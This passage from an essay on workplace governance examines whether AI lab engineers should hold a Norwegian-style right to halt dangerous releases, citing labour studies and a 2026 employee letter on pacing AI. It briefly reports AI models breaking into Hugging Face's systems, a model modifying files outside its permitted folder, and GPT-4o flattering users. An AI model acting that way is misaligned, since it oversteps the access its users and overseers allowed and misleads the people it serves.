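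The representative may halt work if they believe that employees' lives or health are in immediate danger and that nothing else can avert it. For example, they may stop people from working on a roof without fall protection. They may also stop a demolition crew whose rubble may contain asbestos, because even a short exposure could cause illness much later. They may not halt work that causes illness only after long exposure, because there is time to solve the problem in other ways.

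The representative may halt only the dangerous work. If a roof is unsafe, for example, the people on it come down and the rest of the site carries on. The representative must tell the employer immediately and give the reason. Work restarts if they agree on a remedy. If they can't agree, either can contact the Labour Inspection Authority, and the work stays halted until it decides. The Act sets no maximum length for a halt, so an employer cannot end one by waiting.

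A representative who halts work unnecessarily because they overestimated a danger doesn't have to pay the employer damages. But one who halts work for another reason, such as to protest against a plan unrelated to health, may have to. The employer must also make sure that the role doesn't reduce the representative's income or worsen their terms of employment.

Swedish safety representatives have a similar right to stop work. The paper workers' union, Pappers, provides a form for using it, *Skyddsombudsstopp enligt 6 kap 7 § arbetsmiljölagen* (2024). On the form, the representative describes the danger and what could happen if work continued, suggests remedies, and records whether they spoke to the supervisor first and what the supervisor thought. An inspector can then see what the two sides disagree about.

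### How often representatives use the right

Norwegian safety representatives use their right to halt dangerous work fairly often. Andersen, Bråten and Huseby (2025) found in *Kartlegging av verneombudenes arbeid* that 21 percent of 803 representatives had halted work in the past two years because of a danger to life or health. In private goods-producing industries the figure was 30 percent. Many halts probably end within minutes, when somebody fixes the problem without involving an inspector. In earlier surveys of the construction industry, 31 percent of representatives reported a halt in the previous two years, but only 11 percent of business leaders did, perhaps because nobody had told them about the brief ones.

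Of the representatives who had halted work, 44 percent said their colleagues disliked it. Twenty percent, or about 34 people, said management had responded with sanctions, even though the law requires that the role not harm a representative's position. But a third said their colleagues were glad, and 22 percent said management had reacted positively.

An older study, *Partner for arbeidsmiljø* (Torvatn, Forseth and Andersen, 2007), found more goodwill. In its case studies, some representatives met immediate displeasure from colleagues and supervisors, but nobody reported reprisals afterwards. Representatives tried to limit each halt to a few people, a small area and a short time. Kraft and Bansler had feared that representatives would feel like hostages to decisions they had helped to make. In the study's survey, 20 percent did and 56 percent did not. Some participants had volunteered for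 the survey, so it probably overrepresents the most active representatives.

Torvatn and colleagues report that halts led to solutions, but neither study counted the accidents that halts prevented. Counting them would be difficult because the right to stop work applies throughout Norway, so there are no similar Norwegian workplaces without it to compare.

The right to halt work did not give representatives much say over an employer's earlier choices. Of the representatives who saw new technology as at least a moderate challenge at their workplace, only 20 percent told Andersen and colleagues that they had a large influence over its risks.

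### Employees on company boards

Large German companies have two boards. An executive board runs the company, while a supervisory board appoints and dismisses the executives, sets their pay and takes part in major decisions such as large investments. In companies with 501 to 2,000 employees, staff elect a third of the supervisory board. In larger ones they elect half, but the chair, who is usually a shareholder representative, breaks ties.

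On a board of nine, three employee directors would need the support of two shareholder directors to win a vote. The employee directors would still see the same information as the other directors and could question the executives directly.

Until 1994, German stock corporations with 500 or fewer employees generally also had to give staff a third of the board seats. A reform removed this duty for companies that incorporated after 10 August 1994 but kept it for older ones. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) compared companies incorporated in the two years before the cutoff with those incorporated in the two years after. A company that incorporated in July 1994 should be much like one that incorporated that September, except for its employee directors. To check whether a company's age alone made a difference, the researchers made the same comparison among limited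 liability companies, whose rules had not changed.

Wages at companies with employee directors were 0.4 to 2.3 percent higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, and the main estimates ruled out a difference above 4 percent. Output per worker was 2 to 8 percent higher. These companies also had, if anything, more buildings, machinery and other fixed capital, although some economists had predicted that employee directors would push up wages and so discourage investment.

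Finland introduced a milder right in 1991 for companies with at least 150 employees. Staff and management could negotiate the form of representation, and most chose an advisory council. If they couldn't agree, staff could claim 20 percent of the seats on a board or management group. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared how companies above and below the 150-employee threshold changed after the law.

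Output per worker rose by about 7 percent in companies above the size threshold, with a 95 percent confidence interval from less than 1 percent to about 14 percent. Involuntary job losses fell by about 2 percentage points, or 14 percent, though this was during a recession and the effect might be smaller in better times. The law had no effect on periods of sickness, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a large effect. When Finland extended shop-floor representation to smaller companies in 2008, the effects were more limited.

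Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, suggest three reasons why giving employees board seats has changed so little. Employee directors are almost always in a minority, many European workplaces already involve staff informally, and institutions such as industry-wide bargaining may already deal with the same problems. Such institutions are much weaker in the United States, so the European results may not predict what employee directors would do at an American AI lab.

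German employees have more formal power over their daily working conditions. They can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five employees, and the council has co-decision rights over working hours, leave schedules, staff monitoring and dismissal procedures. An engineer's works council could therefore refuse a new shift pattern for safety testers. These rights do not cover whether a product is safe enough for customers.

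None of these studies measured decisions about dangerous products. They measured periods of sickness, which reflect employees' health, and wages and productivity, which reflect many ordinary decisions. If employee directors persuaded one company in a hundred to cancel a disastrous product, the averages would barely change. The studies offer some evidence that giving employees board seats need not damage a company, but they cannot show whether it would make AI models safer.

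A supervisory board would also rarely see a decision as small as the GPT-4o update. Many German companies require the board to approve investments above a certain size. An AI lab could similarly require board approval to release any model that had failed a safety test. Employee directors could then at least make the executives defend the release before a vote.

Employee directors might still come to see decisions as the executives do. When Norway introduced employee directors in 1973, the researcher Stein Bråten warned that they could adopt management's views because management had a more developed understanding of the business. He called this "model power". Torvatn and colleagues thought safety representatives were less vulnerable to it, because they understood the working environment well. Similarly, an engineer on an AI lab's board could challenge a weak safety test, but might find it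 harder to challenge a forecast that a month's delay would ruin the company.

American politicians have proposed employee directors too. Jäger and colleagues cite two Senate proposals that would have applied to larger corporations. The Reward Work Act would have let employees elect a third of the directors, and the Accountable Capitalism Act would have let them elect 40 percent. Shareholders would have kept their majority under both.

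### Safety committees and injury rates

Joint safety committees, in which workers and managers discuss hazards together, deal with safety more directly. *Multinational enforcement of labor law* (Boudreau, 2023) reports a randomised trial of them at 84 Bangladeshi clothing factories with nearly 92,000 workers. Bangladesh had made the committees compulsory after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,134 people, but enforcement was weak. A group of 29 international clothing buyers trained committee members and monitored compliance for six months at half of the factories.

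Committees at those factories met more often and assessed more risks. An index of physical safety and safety awareness improved slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of workers visiting factory clinics fell by 15 to 16 percent. Recorded injuries rose slightly, mainly because factories reported more minor ones. Boudreau thinks stronger committees may have encouraged reporting. If staff at an AI lab likewise reported more incidents after a reform, managers could wrongly conclude that the models had become more dangerous.

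Some months later the factories in the programme still did better on the safety index, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Well-managed factories had improved much more than badly managed ones. Deaths and severe injuries were too rare for the trial to show whether committees prevent them.

Evidence from the United States is less encouraging. In Pennsylvania, a company with a certified safety committee gets a 5 percent discount on its insurance against workplace injuries. *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (Liu, Burns and colleagues, 2010) compared companies that took part with others, using employment data from 1996 to 2006. Injury rates fell no faster at companies with certified committees, according to Safety+Health's *Safety committees see mixed success*. But companies chose whether to join, and some may have set up a committee mainly for the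 discount.

In Bangladesh, the committees seem to have helped mainly by getting workers and managers to share more information. This might help less at an AI lab, where managers often know that a model has failed a test but disagree with staff about what to do next. Neither study tested what happens when employees can stop the work.

### What a right to pause AI work would need

In the invented workshop, nobody knew whether the launch would wait until the failed folder test was repeated. With a right like the Norwegian one, an elected engineer could have delayed the launch. The same engineer might also need to pause a training run, the long computation that produces a model. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can usually resume from the last copy, but they still pay for the idle computers.

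The right-hand column below is one possible design:

| | Norwegian right | Possible right at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Immediate danger to employees' life or health | A model fails a required safety test, or breaks out of its permitted systems during training |
| Holder | A representative whom employees or their unions choose | Elected staff who can read the full test results |
| Scope | Only the dangerous work | One release or one training run |
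| Time limit | None; the halt lasts until the two sides agree or the authority decides | Three days for internal talks, then ten working days for an outside review |
| Outside reviewer | The Labour Inspection Authority | A regulator, or a body that management cannot dismiss |
| Protection | No liability for honest mistakes; no loss of pay or worse terms | The same, plus protection for unvested shares and visa sponsorship |

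The condition that triggers a pause right is the hardest part to write. "Immediate danger" suits an unsafe roof better than a language model, which might do its worst damage months after release. The asbestos example is more useful because users' exposure to a model begins on launch day, even if the harm appears later. By the same reasoning, a pause right would not cover slow effects such as the gradual loss of jobs to AI, because governments and companies have time to respond in other ways.

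A failed test is easy to recognise, but management could avoid a halt by cancelling the test. The representative should therefore also be able to halt a release if a required test is missing. Neither rule would have helped with GPT-4o, because its expert testers had only a vague unease. For such cases, a lab could allow a one-day halt on the judgement of two representatives, which would give people time to investigate without letting a hunch stop a launch for weeks.

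The lab also needs a rule for what happens if the outside reviewer is late. If the pause ends automatically, management gains by withholding evidence until time runs out. If the pause continues, a slow reviewer could keep a harmless model off the market for months. One solution is to end the pause on time only if the company has supplied everything the reviewer asked for.

The reviewer would need access to the unreleased model and enough computing power to repeat the tests. The four outside organisations that now assess models inside OpenAI could probably do this work, but OpenAI chose them. A regulator would be more independent, though it might struggle to hire people with the right skills.

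The Norwegian survey suggests that legal protection would not prevent all retaliation. The Swedish Work Environment Authority's report *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024) describes focus groups in which union participants said that insecure jobs and fear of conflict with managers deter people from becoming safety representatives. An engineer whose visa depends on the employer would have even more to fear. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a danger, but someone who stops a launch would need protection for that as well.

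Technology staff have already asked for or suggested parts of such a right, including a button to stop a product and, at Google DeepMind, the freedom to refuse projects and a seat in deployment reviews. An elected representative could also enforce OpenAI's proposed rule on safety documentation by halting any training run without the required documentation.

### When the danger is to other people

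Norwegian safety representatives protect the workers who elect them. Workers on an unsafe roof could fall, so they have a strong interest in electing someone who will stop the work. When an AI lab releases a dangerous model, most of the people at risk are users and members of the public, who cannot vote for the safety representative. The Norwegian Act also covers only the life and health of people at work, so an engineer could not use it to halt a release just because it endangered customers.

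Staff who own shares may also lose money when a release is late, so they might prefer a representative who never halts anything. Some fear a catastrophe that would affect them too, so their interests partly match the public's. But an elected representative alone is a weak safeguard for people outside the company. They may need their own way to request a review, and the reviewer should answer to the public.

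The evidence is also harder to judge than a missing safety rail on a roof, because the model's poor result on the folder test could have been chance. Even a three-day halt would have given the lab time to run the larger test, once computers were available.

### Objections to a right to pause

Managers would worry about false alarms. A pause is worth its cost on average when

q × H > D

where q is the chance that the pause prevents the harm, H is the size of the harm and D is the cost of the delay. If a three-day pause costs $5 million and the possible harm is $1 billion, q only has to exceed 0.5 percent, so the pause could be worthwhile even if 99 out of 100 turned out to be unnecessary. If the possible harm is only $10 million, q has to exceed 50 percent. The right therefore makes most sense for severe risks. The company may also calculate H differently from the public, because it might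 not have to pay for all the harm to outsiders.

Frequent false alarms could still make people take pauses less seriously. In Norway, representatives seem to use their right to stop work carefully, and their colleagues' displeasure probably gives them another reason to be careful. But they usually stop only a small part of the work. An engineer who stopped the launch of a major model would face far more pressure, so a lab might end up with too few pauses rather than too many.

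Delay can itself be dangerous if the release fixes a security flaw in a model people are already using. The rules could exempt urgent repairs or require the reviewer to decide on them within hours. They could also let the company release the repair separately from the features in dispute.

Each person who sees the details of a dangerous model adds to the risk of a leak. Norwegian safety representatives must keep trade secrets and technical information confidential, though they can tell the employer whatever it needs to know to prevent serious harm. A lab could impose the same duty on its representatives and let the reviewer work only on the lab's secure computers. The notice of a halt could name the failed test without explaining how the model might help someone build a weapon.

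Staff could also misuse a pause to win a pay rise or block a military contract. To reduce this risk, Norway separates the role of safety representative from that of union representative, who handles pay disputes. One person may hold both posts, but the labour inspectorate, Arbeidstilsynet, advises against it. Liability for stopping work in protest also deters misuse.

Motives would be harder to separate at an AI lab. An engineer might oppose a military contract and also believe that the model is unsafe for military use. The outside reviewer could avoid judging motives by checking only whether the trigger had been met. The pause would stand if the model had failed a required test, even if the engineer also disliked the customer, and the launch would go ahead if the model had passed.

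## Competition between labs and the interests engineers represent

If elected engineers paused a release, a rival could still launch a similar model the next day. Competition may therefore leave managers with little power to share with engineers, even if they are willing to share it. Engineers may also represent the public poorly, and the public bears much of the risk. Both objections would apply even at a lab whose management had agreed to co-decision.

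### Why a lab might not delay alone

A lab that holds back a model while its rivals launch may lose customers, influence, and researchers who want to work on the best systems. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic, which he runs, set out to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that others would compete on safety. A lab that has fallen far behind cannot set that example.

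Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a well-known problem in game theory, in which each side does better by acting selfishly, although both would gain from cooperating. Suppose two labs have models with similar flaws, and each could take a month to fix its own. The invented figures below show what the first lab would gain or lose, in millions of dollars, compared with both launching now:

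| | Rival delays | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab delays** | +20 | −40 |
| **Lab launches** | +50 | 0 |

If the rival waits, the lab makes 50 by launching and 20 by waiting. If the rival launches, the lab breaks even by launching too and loses 40 by waiting. It therefore launches either way, and so does the rival. Both end up with nothing, though each would have made 20 if both had waited.

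Giving staff a vote does not change these figures, and representatives who own shares might vote to launch. If they voted to delay, the rival's flawed model would still go on sale.

Some engineers say they feel this pressure in their safety work. Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, wrote that competition seems to push all the labs to minimise their work on catastrophic risks. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks. Both were explaining why they had signed a letter.

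### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Employees of several frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They added that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody had the means to slow the whole field.

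The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to control the speed of automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option to pause rather than an actual pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

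The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day. By 2 August, Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, gave the total as 1,324. An unofficial copy of the first day's list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of all the signatories, 267 were anonymous.

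The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter at the time, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind. The percentages are rough because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn and some Google signatories worked outside DeepMind. Mowshowitz also noticed that xAI was missing.

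Many executives signed beside their staff:

| Company | Senior signatories |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive, and four other co-founders |
| OpenAI | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer; Saachi Jain, head of safety |
| Google DeepMind | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer; Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment |
| Meta | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI |
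| Thinking Machines | John Schulman, chief scientist |

OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories included Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic a few weeks later, and Sofia Liguori of the Google DeepMind union campaign.

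Managers and engineers at the labs evidently share some serious worries, which makes their relationship less hostile than the one Ehn described between Swedish workers and employers. But the letter was an easy test of that agreement because the signatories were asking a government to act, so C, management's cost of conceding in the earlier bargaining condition, was close to zero. Management might even gain, since rules that bound every lab would let it slow down without losing customers to a rival.

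The letter does not specify who decides on a release inside each company. An executive could sign it and overrule a safety tester the next day, arguing that there is not yet a way to slow everyone down. In September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He published this three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

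The letter's effect is also unclear. Nolan later reported that the letter was one reason OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, but Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI's pause.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, complained that the letter played down the chance that AI could destroy civilisation. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter was too soft, but thought stronger wording would have reduced the number of signatures. A public letter from 2025 went much further. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people backed a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it. The lab employees' request had no condition about public support.

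### What one lab can still choose

Labs under similar competitive pressure have made different choices. Anthropic invites staff to comment on its Risk Reports, while OpenAI's governance rules don't include this step. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra while its rivals kept selling their models.

Amodei published a three-step plan on 12 September. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) helps to establish the date. Companies would first give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments would try to reach a global agreement. The second and third steps depend on other people, but Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI announced its own embedded assessments two months later.

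Competition affects some decisions more than others. In the earlier example, a $5 million pause was worth its cost if it had more than a 0.5 percent chance of preventing $1 billion of harm. Suppose customers leave for a rival during the pause, raising its cost to $20 million, and half the harm would happen anyway because the rival's model has the same flaw. The pause can then prevent only $500 million of harm, so it is worth its cost only if its chance of doing so exceeds 4 percent. That threshold is eight times as high, but a serious test failure could still justify the pause.

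How much harm a lab can prevent by acting alone depends on the flaw. If several companies already sell models that can help someone write malicious software, holding back one more may achieve little. But fixing a model that tends to change customers' files without permission protects those customers whatever rivals do. The folder test checks for this second kind of flaw, so competition is a weaker excuse for ignoring it.

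Many safety practices also barely affect a lab's ability to compete. A lab does not lose customers to a rival by naming the person who made the decision in a test report, or by having the tester attend the release meeting.

Longer delays are harder for a lab to manage alone, and antitrust law can make them difficult for labs to arrange together. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause work on it, and other developers should then pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the legal risk grows as companies commit more firmly to pausing together. A lab that pauses alone faces little antitrust risk because it makes no agreement with a competitor. The same should be true of a lab that pauses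 because its own staff refused to approve a release.

Governments could remove some of the disadvantage of being careful, but they disagree about whether to try. On 3 September, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), which called on the labs to negotiate a joint framework for pacing development that third parties could verify. A few days later, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

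Labs can also use competition as an excuse. Alex Bores, one of the five legislators, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. An audit that every lab had to pass would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful, so a company that blames competition for its haste has a reason to support one. Engineers could demand, among other things, that their employers do so.

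### How developers' values differ from the public's

AI developers might be able to restrain their industry from the inside, but they would bring their own values to the task. In *Shaping AI from within*, Selling and Strimling (2026) review research on whether developers are able and willing to exercise power over AI development. Using earlier studies and new data, they find that developers' values and ideological orientations differ significantly from those of the wider public. They also describe the research on developers as limited and often contradictory.

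Selling had already worked on a study of political values in the American technology industry. In the Institute for Futures Studies interview *Unique values among workers in tech*, he said that only people in arts and entertainment were more liberal than technology workers, who were also unusual in their distrust of the establishment. In *The high-tech elite?*, Be'ery and Epstein (2025) found that European technology workers also held liberal values and gave little weight to conservatism. Developers' values differed from those of other occupations, while their non-technical colleagues had values much like those of other elites.

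These studies concern general values, so they cannot be used to predict how an engineer would vote on a failed safety test. Someone who distrusts the establishment might be more willing to challenge a chief executive, but also more willing to dismiss a regulator.

In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers around the world and compared their answers with earlier surveys of the British public (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Eighty-seven percent of the researchers thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, compared with 57 percent of the public. But both groups picked the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

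The contradictions that Selling and Strimling mention are easy to find. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked whether companies should be able to train models on public data without the copyright holders' consent. Of 76 academics and industry professionals, 31 percent were in favour, compared with 4 percent of 212 members of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues asked a similar question and found no such gap. In their survey, 43 percent of industry researchers and 37 percent of the British public wanted companies to get explicit permission, while a quarter of the public didn't know. Loakman and Lin's sample may be unusual, because they recruited people through mailing lists, social media and a survey exchange, and the two surveys also worded their questions differently.

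Developers may also worry about different dangers. Only about 3 percent of the researchers in the 2024 survey named catastrophic or existential risk as their greatest worry, whereas signatories of the 2026 letter were mainly concerned about losing control of AI that improves itself. The two groups are not directly comparable, since 77 percent of the researchers worked in universities or research organisations and AI has advanced considerably since 2024. Still, if lab engineers designed a safety programme alone, they might test thoroughly for loss of control and spend less time on disinformation.

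*From Values to Frameworks* (2026) cites a survey by Jakesch and colleagues (2022), which found that the public and crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, put more emphasis on safety, privacy and performance than AI practitioners did. The practitioners were more likely to prioritise fairness, inclusiveness and dignity.

Unusual values do not make an engineer's test results wrong. IPS Journal's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it too* argues that society needs to listen to technology workers because they can see risks before regulators, lawmakers or the public can. This is a good argument for letting engineers report what they find, but a weaker one for letting them decide what risk is acceptable. In the invented workshop, the old model touched files outside the folder in 4 of 200 runs, and the engineers treated this as the standard for the new one. At that rate, if a million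 customers each used the old model once for a similar task, about 20,000 would have files touched without permission. Any of these customers could reasonably ask why the engineers considered that rate acceptable.

### Engineers who gain from speed and engineers who disagree

Engineers who own shares may lose money from a delay, and fast growth brings promotions and larger research budgets. Loakman and Lin suggest that high pay may give practitioners a conflict of interest, because faster research and successful products can advance their careers while other people's jobs come under threat.

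Staff have also used their power for purposes other than safety. In 2023, about 95 percent of OpenAI's employees reportedly signed the letter demanding their chief executive's return, compared with about 3 percent who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the company had grown so much and few people may have heard about the second letter in time. But it suggests that engineers do not automatically unite around safety. Most developers in Miklian and Hoelscher's survey also said they would go along with pressure to restrict people's freedoms.

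Even people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought slowing the race was necessary for survival, and his colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that deliberate pacing without proper care could do more harm than good, and Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead.

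Some people in the industry may not share even the basic aim of keeping humans in charge. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* describes a small group who are indifferent to whether AIs take over, or would even prefer it. This is one observer's impression, but it is a reason not to assume that technical staff speak for humanity.

Electing representatives would show which views have the most support among staff, but safety testers could easily lose to colleagues who work on products. A lab could reserve some seats for testers. It could also require representatives to publish their reasons when they approve a model that failed a test, which would make it harder for them to approve one for the sake of their own bonuses.

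### Who else has a claim to take part

The early Scandinavian projects began by involving the workers who would have to live with the system. They still left people out, and UTOPIA's plans suffered when journalists opposed a design that graphic workers had helped make. Elmqvist and colleagues argue more broadly that people who use AI or live with its consequences should have a say in how companies conceive, train and deploy it.

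By this standard, lab engineers have a claim to take part because safety practices are their daily work, but so do many people outside the lab:

| Group | What they can contribute | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Data workers, who label examples and rate answers | Knowledge of what the instructions reward and which cases they leave out | They often work for outside contractors and may never meet the engineers |
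| Other contractors | Experience of testing or running the systems | A client can end their contract, and California's SB 53 protects only certain employees who report a danger |
| Users | Knowledge of what a model does in ordinary use | There are hundreds of millions of them, with different needs |
| People affected who don't use the model | Experience of harms such as fraud or lost work | Companies may not know who they are |

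Data workers might have noticed early that GPT-4o flattered users. A model can learn to flatter if raters prefer flattering answers and training rewards the answers they prefer. A rater who compares hundreds of pairs of answers may spot this pattern, but an ordinary rating form records only which answer the rater preferred.

Asking users which model they prefer is a poor substitute for participation. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, and the trial users liked the version that flattered them. If a group of users had met for a day to discuss what they wanted from a chatbot over several months of use, some might have said they didn't want it to encourage their worst ideas.

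Outsiders can also contribute to technical work. Elmqvist and colleagues cite a project in which people without formal training helped build machine translation for more than 30 African languages, producing new data and tests. A lab could similarly pay people to write safety tests in languages they speak but its engineers don't. Elmqvist and colleagues also cite a study that found most participatory AI projects start after developers have settled the main design. A public panel that first sees a model three days before launch would be in the same position as a union that learns of a computer system after the employer has ordered it.

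### Combining staff with outside representatives

Amodei's embedded evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how its models behave. They could also make it harder for executives to ignore engineers, because somebody outside the chain of command would see the same results. But Amodei's plan gives them no vote on releases. They are also technical specialists, so they might share the engineers' view of what matters. The legislators' framework has a similar gap. The labs would negotiate it and third parties would verify it, but staff and the people AI affects would have no defined role.

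A company panel representing the public could handle decisions too small or too frequent for a legislature, such as how many failures a test should allow. It could not replace legislation, because elected governments already represent the public and have a better claim to do so. Amodei himself writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and hopes a slower pace would leave time for public debate.

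Suppose a lab created a release panel with three managers, three elected staff and three outside members, and required five votes to hold back a model. No group could stop a release alone, but any two could together. If the managers all voted to release, the outside members would need at least two staff to vote with them. If the managers and staff all wanted to launch because they owned shares, the outside members would lose six to three.

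The lab could require only four votes for a short delay and keep the threshold at five for a longer one. The three outside members and one worried engineer could then hold a model for a few days while someone repeated the test. This would protect the public better than a staff veto alone, and it would help an engineer whose colleagues wanted to launch.

The choice of outside members would matter as much as the voting rule. If management appoints them, it can pick people who seldom object. A regulator could appoint some, consumer groups or unions of contractors could nominate others, and the lab could draw a few by lot from volunteers among its users. At least one seat should go to data workers, whom neither the company's staff nor the public members would otherwise represent.

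The outside members would also need training, pay and time to question the engineers without managers present. The graphic workers in UTOPIA spent months learning what computers could do before they designed anything. A newcomer who gets a 200-page risk report the night before a vote can do little except trust whoever wrote it. Some details, such as how a model might help make a weapon, would have to stay with a few members with security clearance. The others could still decide how much risk the public should accept, as long as the engineers explained the size of the risk in plain language.
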